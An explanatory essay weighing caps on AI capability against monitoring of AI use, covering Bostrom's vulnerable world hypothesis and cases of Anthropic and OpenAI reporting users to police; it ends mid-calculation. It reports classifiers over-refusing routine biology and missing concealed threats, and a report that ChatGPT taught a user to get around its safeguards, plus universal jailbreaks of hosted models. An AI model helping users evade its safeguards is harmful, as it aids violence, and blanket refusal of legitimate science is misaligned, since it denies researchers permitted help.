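# Capping AI capability as an alternative to monitoring its use

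## What a cap on AI capability is, and what monitoring of use is

A general AI system can do many kinds of intellectual work, and some of that work is dangerous in the wrong hands. Governments and AI companies have two broad ways to deal with this. A capability cap limits how capable an AI system may become, or may be when its developer releases it, regardless of who uses it or why. Use monitoring doesn't limit the system's capability, but tracks what people do with it to find and stop harmful uses. AI companies already monitor use. For some years caps appeared mainly in treaty drafts, but OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has now taken up the idea. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, of November 2026, proposes limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may surpass people.

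Someone might ask an AI system why a virus is growing poorly in the laboratory and what to change. A vaccine researcher might well ask this, because makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Someone planning to release that pathogen could send the same message. The vaccine example comes from Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post about one of the company's Claude models. The post also describes how scientists developing captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

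In both cases the beneficial and dangerous abilities rest on the same knowledge, so removing one removes the other. This entanglement also occurs in specialised AI models. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists used protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences much as chatbots learn patterns in text, to predict the fitness of virus variants and whether they would escape immunity. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) credits these models with speeding up work on vaccines and treatments. The same predictions could also help someone who wanted a variant that escapes immunity.

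Some harmful capabilities are more entangled with useful ones than others. A developer could perhaps withhold the recipe for one particular toxin and lose little else. The ability to work out why an experiment failed is much harder to remove without losing legitimate uses, since every laboratory scientist relies on it. Where entanglement is strong, a cap denies help to both the vaccine researcher and the attacker. Whoever monitors use has to tell them apart by something other than the question, such as who they are or what else they have asked.

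### How developers build and run a model

Developers make a model in two stages. In pretraining, they have it predict a very large body of text, piece by piece, and adjust its internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) to improve the predictions. In post-training, they train it further to follow instructions, use tools, work through long problems and refuse certain requests. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that post-training methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. If he is right, pretraining largely fixes a model's general capability before anyone decides what the model is for, which helps explain why people who want a cap so often focus on it.

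Running the finished model is called inference. Pretraining happens once for each base model, while inference happens every time somebody asks a question. With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls or rents. The user sends a question to those servers, and they return an answer. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights as a file, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model.

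### Where a cap can sit

A cap can apply to computing power. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model; DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) drafts an agreement that would prohibit training above a set amount of compute worldwide. A later draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes limiting what the trained system can do as preferable, but limits operations instead because they are easier to define and measure. Compute is an imperfect measure of capability, since better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. A cap can also apply to inference, when the trained model is run. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026),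 a column on a conference where several speakers favoured limiting how intelligent AI may become, mentions restrictions on how much computing power a system has available and how many copies of itself it may run.

A developer can also cap capability by leaving documents on dangerous subjects out of the training data. This works only to the extent that the dangerous subject can be separated from the rest of biology, and someone who has the model's weights may be able to train the missing knowledge back in. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* therefore judges filtering insufficient on its own. Limits on research also count as caps, because research produces better methods, which make a compute limit less effective. The 2025 draft agreement would restrict work on more efficient algorithms, and Newton raises the possibility of restricting the use of frontier models, the most capable at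 a given time, for AI research.

The most direct cap is on measured capability. The developer tests the model and, if the model scores above a set limit, must either stop or show that its safeguards are good enough before continuing. OpenAI proposed a cap of this kind in November 2026 but left open where the first limit should be, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Such a cap is difficult because a developer has to train a model at least part of the way before anyone can test it, and because rival companies would have to agree on the test.

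The last form of limit applies to release. The developer trains the model but withholds it, or gives it only to chosen organisations. Newton thinks this limit is arguably already in operation. It gives up fewer benefits than the other limits because the selected users still benefit. However, it leaves a dangerous model that the developer has to protect from thieves and from misuse by its own staff.

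### Reporting thresholds and limits on pace

Many rules that mention a compute figure do not prohibit anything. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how governments could verify AI agreements, distinguishes strict thresholds, above which an activity is prohibited, from regulated thresholds, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Only a strict threshold is a cap. Of the eight proposals compared, four give figures. Their strict limits on training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference, and three of the four also set a lower, regulated threshold.

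The same compute threshold can serve as a cap or as a trigger for extra duties. One of those proposals would ban training above 10²⁵ operations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify models with "systemic risk", which then carry extra duties. A licence falls somewhere between the two, because an authority that can refuse one can turn a threshold into a cap at any time.

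A limit on pace governs how quickly AI capability may grow but sets no ceiling. Its best-known advocate is Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", only that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports Anthropic's own first steps. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to improve later ones, and it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

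A limit on pace means that the vaccine researcher and the attacker both get the stronger model later, which helps if somebody uses the delay to build defences. A cap is harder to tell apart from a pace limit when it can move. Constantin reports, for example, that OpenAI's limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Unlike a waiting period, which ends on a set date, a movable cap like this ends when the evidence is good enough, so it could last indefinitely.

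### Where use can be watched

The developer of a hosted model can monitor conversations, usually with classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. When a classifier detects a sensitive biology question to Fable 5, Anthropic passes the question to Opus 5, a model with less biological skill. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked in this way. This was monitoring, because the model still had its full ability and Anthropic could withhold it only by having software check every request, though to users it must have looked like a cap on biology.

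Such checks make mistakes in both directions. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of AI models and the software that lets them act as agents, using routine research tasks and tasks with a concealed threat. The systems refused a significant share of the legitimate work and failed to recognise many of the threats. This was partly because they responded more to the wording of a request than to its biology, so they could refuse an innocent task with alarming keywords and let through a hazard hidden in a protein structure file. Better detection would reduce both kinds of error, but developers would still have to decide how much risk to accept in truly ambiguous requests. According to *BioTIER* (2026), some developers currently refuse broad categories of biology to be safe, while others allow more and accept that some misuse may follow.

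Monitoring an account for a month may reveal what a person intends, which a single message seldom does. A developer can also ask for proof of identity or profession. Anthropic runs a verification programme that gives life science professionals more permissive safeguards. The vaccine researcher can get help this way if she tells the company who she is, but an attacker with a real laboratory post can also apply.

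Computing providers can also monitor customers, though in less detail. A company that rents out AI chips knows who its customer is, how many chips the customer has and for how long. It can notice a large training run or refuse a suspicious client, even if it never sees what the customer's model writes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that a society might need to go further and monitor its whole population, at home and at work, if almost anyone could build a weapon of mass destruction. Each broader kind of monitoring can reach people whom the narrower kinds miss, but it also covers many more who have done nothing wrong.

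### Few developers, more than a billion users

Much of the appeal of a cap comes from the number of people that monitoring would have to cover. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it had passed a billion active users, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By December, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom just over 100 million paid, according to the Chinese news site DoNews in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Roughly nine in ten users therefore leave no payment record that might help to identify them. If a monitoring system wrongly flagged one user in ten thousand each week, it would flag 120,000 innocent people a week, and the company would need staff to investigate them or would have to block them automatically.

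By contrast, only a handful of companies are at the frontier, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Even a much wider count is small. The 2025 agreement puts the number of models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations at between 50 and 100 in the middle of that year, and one company may train several, so an inspectorate could visit every developer.

A cap would be hard to impose even on a small number of companies. Newton points out that the means to enforce one do not exist yet, that no single company or country could do it alone, and that the US government of the day opposes the idea. A cap also needs nearly everyone to comply. Lotz quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A limit that one of them ignored might therefore hold the frontier back for only about that long. Monitoring depends less on cooperation, because a company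 that watches its own users well stops some misuse of its own model whatever its competitors do.

### Why open-weight models escape the developer's view

All monitoring of conversations and accounts depends on the model running where the developer can see it. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains that the developer of a closed model can see who is using it and for what, and can update, restrict or withdraw it. An open-weight model is a file that people can copy, alter and run on their own machines, and the developer cannot see what they ask or withdraw it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* gives the example of Z.ai, which can guard the service it hosts but has no such protection once somebody runs the weights elsewhere.

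The safeguards on hosted models can be bypassed too. A universal jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards generally, and the same article reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of them in two closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. But Google and xAI can fix a hosted model for every user at once.

Some monitoring is still possible after a model's weights are published. Many people run open-weight models on rented hardware, where the computing provider could take over some of it from the developer. Developers can also build invisible watermarks into a model's output. Users can remove them, but the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) still rates them as valuable for studying how AI-generated content spreads. Watermarks help after the content has been produced, and they reveal little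 about who requested what. For a model on a privately owned machine, the realistic options are to limit its capabilities before publication or to monitor the owner.

This weakens the monitoring of hosted models too, because an attacker whom Anthropic turns away can try the best open-weight model instead. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of open-weight AI and its regulation, finds that these models are rapidly closing the performance gap with closed ones. It also says they enable breakthrough research and give more people access to powerful tools, benefits that a ban on publishing weights would put at risk.

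### What to ask of any cap or monitoring scheme

Any assessment of a scheme should start with what it limits, because rules about operations, test scores and publication can all be called caps, and a developer may satisfy one while breaking another.

Monitoring use means watching users, while a cap requires verification, some way of checking that developers keep to it. These checks may extend to chip owners and researchers. A cap reduces surveillance only if the checks are less intrusive than monitoring users would be.

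How much people lose under a restriction depends on what they can still use. When Fable 5 passes a virologist's question to Opus 5, she loses the difference in capability between the two models, which may be small for a routine question and large for drug design. Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research because dual-use requests are blocked.

The harm that still gets through should also be compared with what an attacker could do without the model. Anthropic measures uplift, the capabilities that a malicious person gains from a model and could not find anywhere else. If an attacker can get equal help from a textbook or a file already on his computer, neither capping the next model nor monitoring its users takes that help away.

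## Bostrom's easy bomb: when banning knowledge leads to watching everyone

People were arguing over whether to give up dangerous technologies or police their use long before today's AI systems existed. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, called for limits on genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building devices on the scale of molecules). In the twentieth century, nuclear weapons had required rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to need large facilities. Joy feared that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse the newer technologies, and that whatever an attacker made could copy itself. His remedy, which he called relinquishment, was to stop developing the most dangerous technologies and pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

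Joy's precedent was the United States, which had abandoned biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do so. It had realised that the weapons would take great effort to create but that terrorists could easily copy them afterwards. Joy thought that verifying a wider relinquishment would be difficult but possible, and that the difficulty would depend on how easily inspectors could tell forbidden work from legitimate work. Nuclear technology was comparatively easy to verify, because its military and commercial uses were reasonably separate and instruments could detect the radioactivity from tests. Companies were developing the newer technologies for ordinary markets, so inspectors would have to monitor commercial research, in laboratories and online, on an unprecedented scale. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

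The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, accepted that the dangers were real but disagreed, in *Promise and Peril* (2000), about how much to give up. He argued that a general trend towards smaller components leads to nanotechnology, and that many separate projects are pursuing it, so there is no single programme to close. The biotechnology that might produce a pathogen had already produced human insulin and better AIDS treatments. A broad ban would also drive research underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people.

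Kurzweil preferred what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. Under one proposed guideline, nanotechnologists would give up only devices that can replicate in a natural environment. Another proposal, the "broadcast architecture", would make a device fetch its replication instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them. AI developers try something similarly narrow when they filter dangerous biology out of training data.

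In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil (2003) warned a committee of the US House of Representatives that giving up nanotechnology would mean giving up essentially all technology, which would take a "Brave New World totalitarian scenario". Kurzweil (2004), in *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, made the same point about genetics and robotics. But his own alternative also involved some surveillance. In 2000 he had listed computer-assisted surveillance by the police among the protections that society would need, alongside regulators and defensive technologies.

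### A bomb made from glass, metal and a battery

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom uses a thought experiment to work through why a ban on knowledge would require a totalitarian state. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard and expensive to make. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. He imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, makes this discovery, and asks what Szilard could do about it.

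Szilard would first try secrecy. He could ask the physicists most likely to make the same discovery to stop publishing, as the real Szilard did with partial success. Few would agree without knowing why, but telling them would spread the secret. Meanwhile, physics would keep advancing until any inventive science student could work out the method.

Suppose Szilard then persuades President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The government would have to close university physics departments and force out staff and students, and it couldn't publicly explain why. The ban itself would reveal that there was something to find. Physicists with no work would speculate, and some would guess correctly and share the answer to impress colleagues. An opponent of the ban might publish the secret in protest. Government employees would let details slip, and scientists abroad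 would make the discovery independently.

Bostrom adds that when many people can each reveal a secret independently, the chance that at least one does so approaches certainty as their number grows. If 500 physicists know the secret and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of publishing it, the chance that all keep quiet is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent.

Once the method was public, the government would have to remove the ingredients. It couldn't remove metal, because civilisation depends on it. It could ban glass production and confiscate windowpanes, but broken pieces would remain scattered across the landscape for years. It could seize batteries and magnets, but some people would hide theirs first. Bostrom thinks the political will for these measures would probably appear after a few cities had been destroyed. The state would then punish possession harshly, perhaps with execution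 on the spot. To find offenders, it would pay informants, raid homes frequently and monitor digital communications continuously.

That is Bostrom's optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb. The knowledge becomes dangerous again as soon as survivors relearn how to make sheet glass and electricity.

The governments in this story first try to restrict an idea, and then some materials. They resort to watching everyone because anyone can remember the idea and every house contains the materials. A ban on something so common can only work if the state can find out what people have at home.

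### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Informally, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. The exact version is that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain a set of capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall in global GDP of more than half lasting over a decade.

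The "semi-anarchic default condition" is Bostrom's name for the present world order, which he defines by three features:

- **Limited capacity for preventive policing.** States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
- **Limited capacity for global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
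- **Diverse motivations.** A large population of people and states has a wide and recognisably human range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Whether a weapon makes the world vulnerable in this sense depends on how easy it is to make and how much damage one use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead produce, in that year, a pathogen that would kill billions when released at a single point, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years, since only one team anywhere would have to succeed.

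Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen names a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which is that humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable, even if policing and government stay as weak as they are. Nielsen believed something like this for most of his life, and complains that many technology enthusiasts treat it as obvious without arguing for it.

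### Four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world

Bostrom lists four conditions that could in principle prevent catastrophe even if the hypothesis is true: restricted technological development, a population without the usual range of human motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance.

Bostrom sees limited promise in restricting technology. To stop technological development, governments would have to end almost all inventive activity everywhere, which he considers a catastrophe in itself. Like Kurzweil, he accepts narrower limits. He would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, for instance, because it could let people make bomb material with less energy or in a smaller plant. He would also slow dangerous technologies relative to protective ones to give defences a better chance of arriving in time, but this doesn't help if no adequate defence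 is possible.

Changing people's motives does little against an easy bomb unless almost nobody is left who would use it. Suppose a thousand people are willing to attack, and devastating civilisation could take anywhere from one to a thousand attacks, with each tenfold range equally likely. Devastation is then certain. A campaign of moral education that halves the number of willing attackers lowers the chance only to about 90 per cent. Bostrom roughly estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut this kind of risk by 5 or 10 per cent.

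That leaves policing and global governance. Governance matters partly because an attack could come from a country that declined to police its people. It also matters where states themselves are the danger, for example if the first country to launch its nuclear weapons could expect to survive. But policing would be the main defense against individuals with easy bombs.

Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station. The officer can ask the wearer to explain or to show more, and can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may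 take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them, while other people and software watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of all the ways such a system could be used.

Bostrom calculates that if the price fell to about US$140 per person per year, the scheme could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global GDP. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the scheme would plausibly save money overall, even without counting the catastrophes it might prevent, because it would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and much of the cost of police, courts and prisons.

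A state couldn't wait for the black ball before building the surveillance system. Bostrom expects construction to take many years, while the warning might be as short as hours or days, for example if a blogger explained how anyone could misuse a newly published laboratory result. He therefore considers building the capacity in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He concedes that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism" and is risky even if nobody intends to use it that way.

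Bostrom acknowledges other risks. Despots could use surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion. An intolerant majority could impose its views on every part of life, and people who believed that everything they did was recorded might become cautious and conventional. If the wrong group captured a world government, it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Bostrom argues that the risk of a black ball is a reason for stronger policing and governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

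### Replies to the surveillance scheme

One objection is that very few people want a catastrophe, and those who do may lack the competence to cause one. This is reasonable for weapons that are hard to build, since a small group of fanatics is unlikely to include the necessary specialists. It is much weaker for an easy bomb, which by assumption requires none. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would attack whatever the punishment, or more than 8,000 people in today's population. That figure is a guess, but the argument would hold with a much smaller one, because a few hundred people acting independently could each destroy a city.

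The danger of abuse is harder to answer, and the scheme's finances make it worse. The projected saving depends on using the tags against ordinary crime, so a government would have a reason from the start to use them for more than preventing mass murder. In some countries, ordinary crime includes peaceful protest.

The state would also make many mistakes. Bostrom predicts that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. At that ratio, locking up 8,000 plotters would mean imprisoning 800,000 innocent people. He suggests that the tags might then replace prison, and only people on a list of suspects would have to wear them.

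Surveillance might also create some of the attackers it is meant to stop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom takes little interest in who belongs to the apocalyptic residual or how they came to be in it. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of them. His example is Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A fictional example, however believable, is not evidence of how many people would be radicalised this way. If Bostrom's arithmetic is right, it also weakens this objection, because doubling the willing attackers from 500 to 1,000 would raise the chance of devastation only from about 90 per cent to certainty. The extra attackers would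 matter more if surveillance let many attackers through.

Ćirković wants to stop dangerous technologies before anyone invents them. Researchers would map how technologies depend on one another, identify the branches that lead to black balls and leave those unexplored. He offers this as an addition to Bostrom's proposals. It would make narrow relinquishment easier, because a government could see which few lines of research to avoid. But the researchers who drew the map would face Szilard's problem, because a good map of undiscovered weapons would help anyone who wanted to build them. Bostrom also warns that assessing risks can add to them by producing dangerous information.

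Nielsen regards the surveillance scheme as an extreme measure, best considered only if the hypothesis is very likely true and a catastrophic technology is close. He suspects there are other solutions. Still, he asks whether surveillance could be designed to protect liberty, an aim he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". The system would have to detect and suppress catastrophic threats while leaving people at least as free as they are now. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, some mathematical and others practical.

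Nielsen takes some encouragement from how poorly designed existing systems are, because that leaves plenty of room for improvement. Most have little outside oversight, seldom divide the work among organisations with different motives and often face no competition. Bostrom similarly suggests that several independent parties should have to consent before the system operates and that each official should see only the information she needs. Neither presents a working design. Cryptography could perhaps enforce the rules about who sees what, but it couldn't stop a later government from changing those rules or replacing the system.

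Kurzweil would answer that people can build defences. He pointed out that the damage from computer viruses was worth less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers, because people who understood viruses built protections against them. Bostrom agrees that a period of vulnerability ends when affordable protection arrives, but he doubts that protection against nuclear explosions is possible, so a world with easy bombs might stay vulnerable permanently.

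### Scarce material and what it spares everyone else

The real world has had nuclear weapons since 1945 without freedom tags. Nine states possess them, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group ever has. Secrecy about how bombs work explains little of this. Nielsen recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, said one way of making a crude bomb was so simple that he didn't want to explain it. Building it would still have required kilograms of a plutonium compound. Nobody knows an easy way to make that compound, and states control its distribution under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

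A nuclear bomb is hard to get because of its fissile material, not its energy. Nielsen calculates that the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000 as electricity, whereas the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 money. Because the obstacle is a material, states can guard the places that make and store it, and leave students free to learn nuclear physics and everyone free to own windows and batteries.

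Bostrom thinks restricting access to materials works very well against some threats. It fails when the ingredients are already everywhere or when too much of the economy needs them. Joy's remark about verification adds the requirement that inspectors can tell dangerous uses from legitimate ones. A state can avoid watching everyone if attackers need an input that few people can produce or obtain, and if its misuse is recognisable.

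Scarcity of this kind may not last. Bostrom worries that laser enrichment could make bomb material easier to produce in secret, which would leave inspectors with many more buildings to check. But scarcity can also be created on purpose. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could synthesise DNA for everyone, so laboratories wouldn't need their own machines. Biologists would give up some convenience and some privacy about their orders, but nobody would have to film them at work. The broadcast architecture would create a similar scarcity for replicating machines by keeping their instructions on a server. Hosted AI models already work somewhat like this.

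The same condition decides whether a cap on AI capability can spare people from surveillance. The cap can be enforced without watching everyone only while dangerous capability depends on something about as scarce as plutonium. Specialised AI chips are the usual candidate, and inspectors could then visit only the owners of large numbers of them. Better training methods weaken this kind of enforcement much as laser enrichment would weaken nuclear controls.

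Joy observed that ideas, unlike uranium or plutonium, need no mining or refining and that people can copy them freely. The same is true of a finished model's weights, so controlling the scarce input gives the most protection before a dangerous model has been trained and published. If such a model could run on an ordinary home computer, a government enforcing the cap would have to search people's homes for copies, much as the government in Bostrom's story had to search for glass.

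## Conversation monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI

In Bostrom's imagined surveillance state, software watches everyone and passes anything suspicious to an officer. Anthropic and OpenAI run a much narrower version of this. Their software checks what people type into Claude and ChatGPT, and reviewers read some of what it flags. The companies see little of a user's life outside the chat, and anyone who dislikes the monitoring can stop using the product. Still, the software has to check the great majority of users, who don't intend to harm anyone, and both companies have given police what some users wrote.

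### From a flagged message to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) explains how the company handles talk of violence. Some of its detection software is simple, such as hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal files. Classifiers and AI models that reason about a conversation detect content that can't be matched against a list.

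When the software flags something, a trained reviewer examines it with the surrounding conversation and any relevant earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, decide that the user has broken the rules, or send the case for closer review. A ban may also cover the user's other accounts, and OpenAI tries to stop banned users from opening new ones. Banned users can appeal. OpenAI does not tell anyone else about most bans for violence.

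A small number of cases get a fuller investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria and consult mental health and behavioural experts about the hard ones. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The user doesn't have to mention a target, a weapon and a time. OpenAI treats people who seem likely to harm only themselves differently. According to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*, an earlier statement of OpenAI's policy kept those cases from the police to protect users' privacy.

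Anthropic also combines real-time classifiers with human review. According to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private* (2026), its policy on government requests is to hand over user information only when valid legal process requires it, except in an emergency involving imminent physical harm or death. The company's privacy policy is looser. The version in force since 10 September, quoted in Constantin's *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (2026), allows disclosure that Anthropic believes in good faith is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". This wording doesn't require the harm to be imminent or to involve physical injury.

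Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, complains that Anthropic's policies state what the company may do but not who decides, how quickly, or what threshold applies. Users can't tell from the policies what would get a conversation reported.

### Two threats typed to Claude

On Saturday 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. Early the next morning she wrote of a "last chance" and mentioned that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, according to the arrest report, and a review team read them because they were so severe, then reported them to law enforcement. Anthropic has not publicly confirmed this sequence.

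Deputies arrested her at home without incident. Court records date the charge to 30 September, the same day a local news outlet reported the arrest, and wider coverage followed in October. She is charged with making a written threat, a second-degree felony in Florida (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). The court scheduled her arraignment for 2 November.

According to the sheriff, the defendant told investigators that she used AI like a "diary". The charge concerns what she wrote, so a conviction would not establish that she was going to attack anyone. If she believed nobody would read the messages, her lawyer may well question whether she was threatening anyone.

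Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported another user to the police in San Francisco. Brinsa, citing a local newspaper, writes that on a Friday afternoon the man told Claude he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as his target. Anthropic notified the police at nine the following Tuesday morning and banned his account. He told the newspaper he had been joking. By 4 September the police had neither arrested nor charged him. A spokesperson for Anthropic said the safeguards had worked as intended, but the man would have had the whole weekend to act if he had been serious. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* (2026) counts the Florida conversation as at least the third of its kind to reach police since August.

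A capability cap would have made no difference in either case. Both users allegedly announced an intention to shoot people, which they could have typed into even the weakest chatbot. Monitoring detected them because they put that intention in writing. A user who asks why a virus is growing poorly, without giving a reason for asking, gives a reviewer much less evidence of intent.

### The account that OpenAI closed before Tumbler Ridge

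On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shot her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 at her former school, and then herself. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, says that in June 2025 OpenAI had flagged her conversations about gun violence. OpenAI closed her account but did not tell the police. According to a summary on the OECD's database of AI incidents, *OpenAI Detected Violent Intent in ChatGPT User Before Canadian Mass Shooting* (2026), the company's reason was that it lacked evidence of an imminent threat.

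The detection system had therefore picked out the right person, and the dispute is about what OpenAI did next. On 21 September 2026, British Columbia sued the company in federal court in San Francisco. The province alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police, and that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them. It cites whistleblowers who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*.

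Requiring an imminent threat is a sensible safeguard against sending armed officers to the home of anyone who writes something frightening, but it works poorly when someone talks about gun violence in June and attacks in February. A lower threshold might have led to a warning, but it would also have covered other users who wrote similar things and never hurt anyone. Outsiders don't know how many such users there were, so they can't judge whether OpenAI missed an obvious danger or a case that looked like thousands of others. Closing the account took away the tool, but it also meant that OpenAI could no longer see what she was asking on that account, and nobody else took over monitoring her.

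OpenAI changed its rules after the attack. Machine Brief's *OpenAI Would Now Alert Police About the Canadian Shooter* reports that the new protocols would have led the company to call the police about the shooter, but Machine Brief is an aggregator, so this is weak evidence. Altman apologised to the town in April 2026, and the criteria OpenAI published that month explicitly account for users who never state a full plan. The province claims that OpenAI never delivered the reforms it had promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

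More changes came on 30 October. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even when they show no sign of violent intent. Since July, parents with accounts linked to a teenager's have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence.

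ChatGPT will also give all users less detail about past mass attacks, even when the same detail is available elsewhere online. OpenAI wrote that these limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". The limits are closer to a cap than to monitoring because they ignore intent. A historian of terrorism gets no more detail than someone looking for an attack to imitate, presumably because OpenAI can't reliably tell their questions apart.

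British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code so that somebody is accountable for what AI does (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). She also said that OpenAI had refused to give the province the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). A journalist later obtained some of the conversations and reported that ChatGPT had taught the attacker to get around its safeguards. The federal government said the report raised serious questions about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, 2026).

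### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a billion people use a chat service, 1,000 of them are planning serious harm, and a classifier catches 99 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Both rates are invented and probably generous for software that has to infer intent from text.

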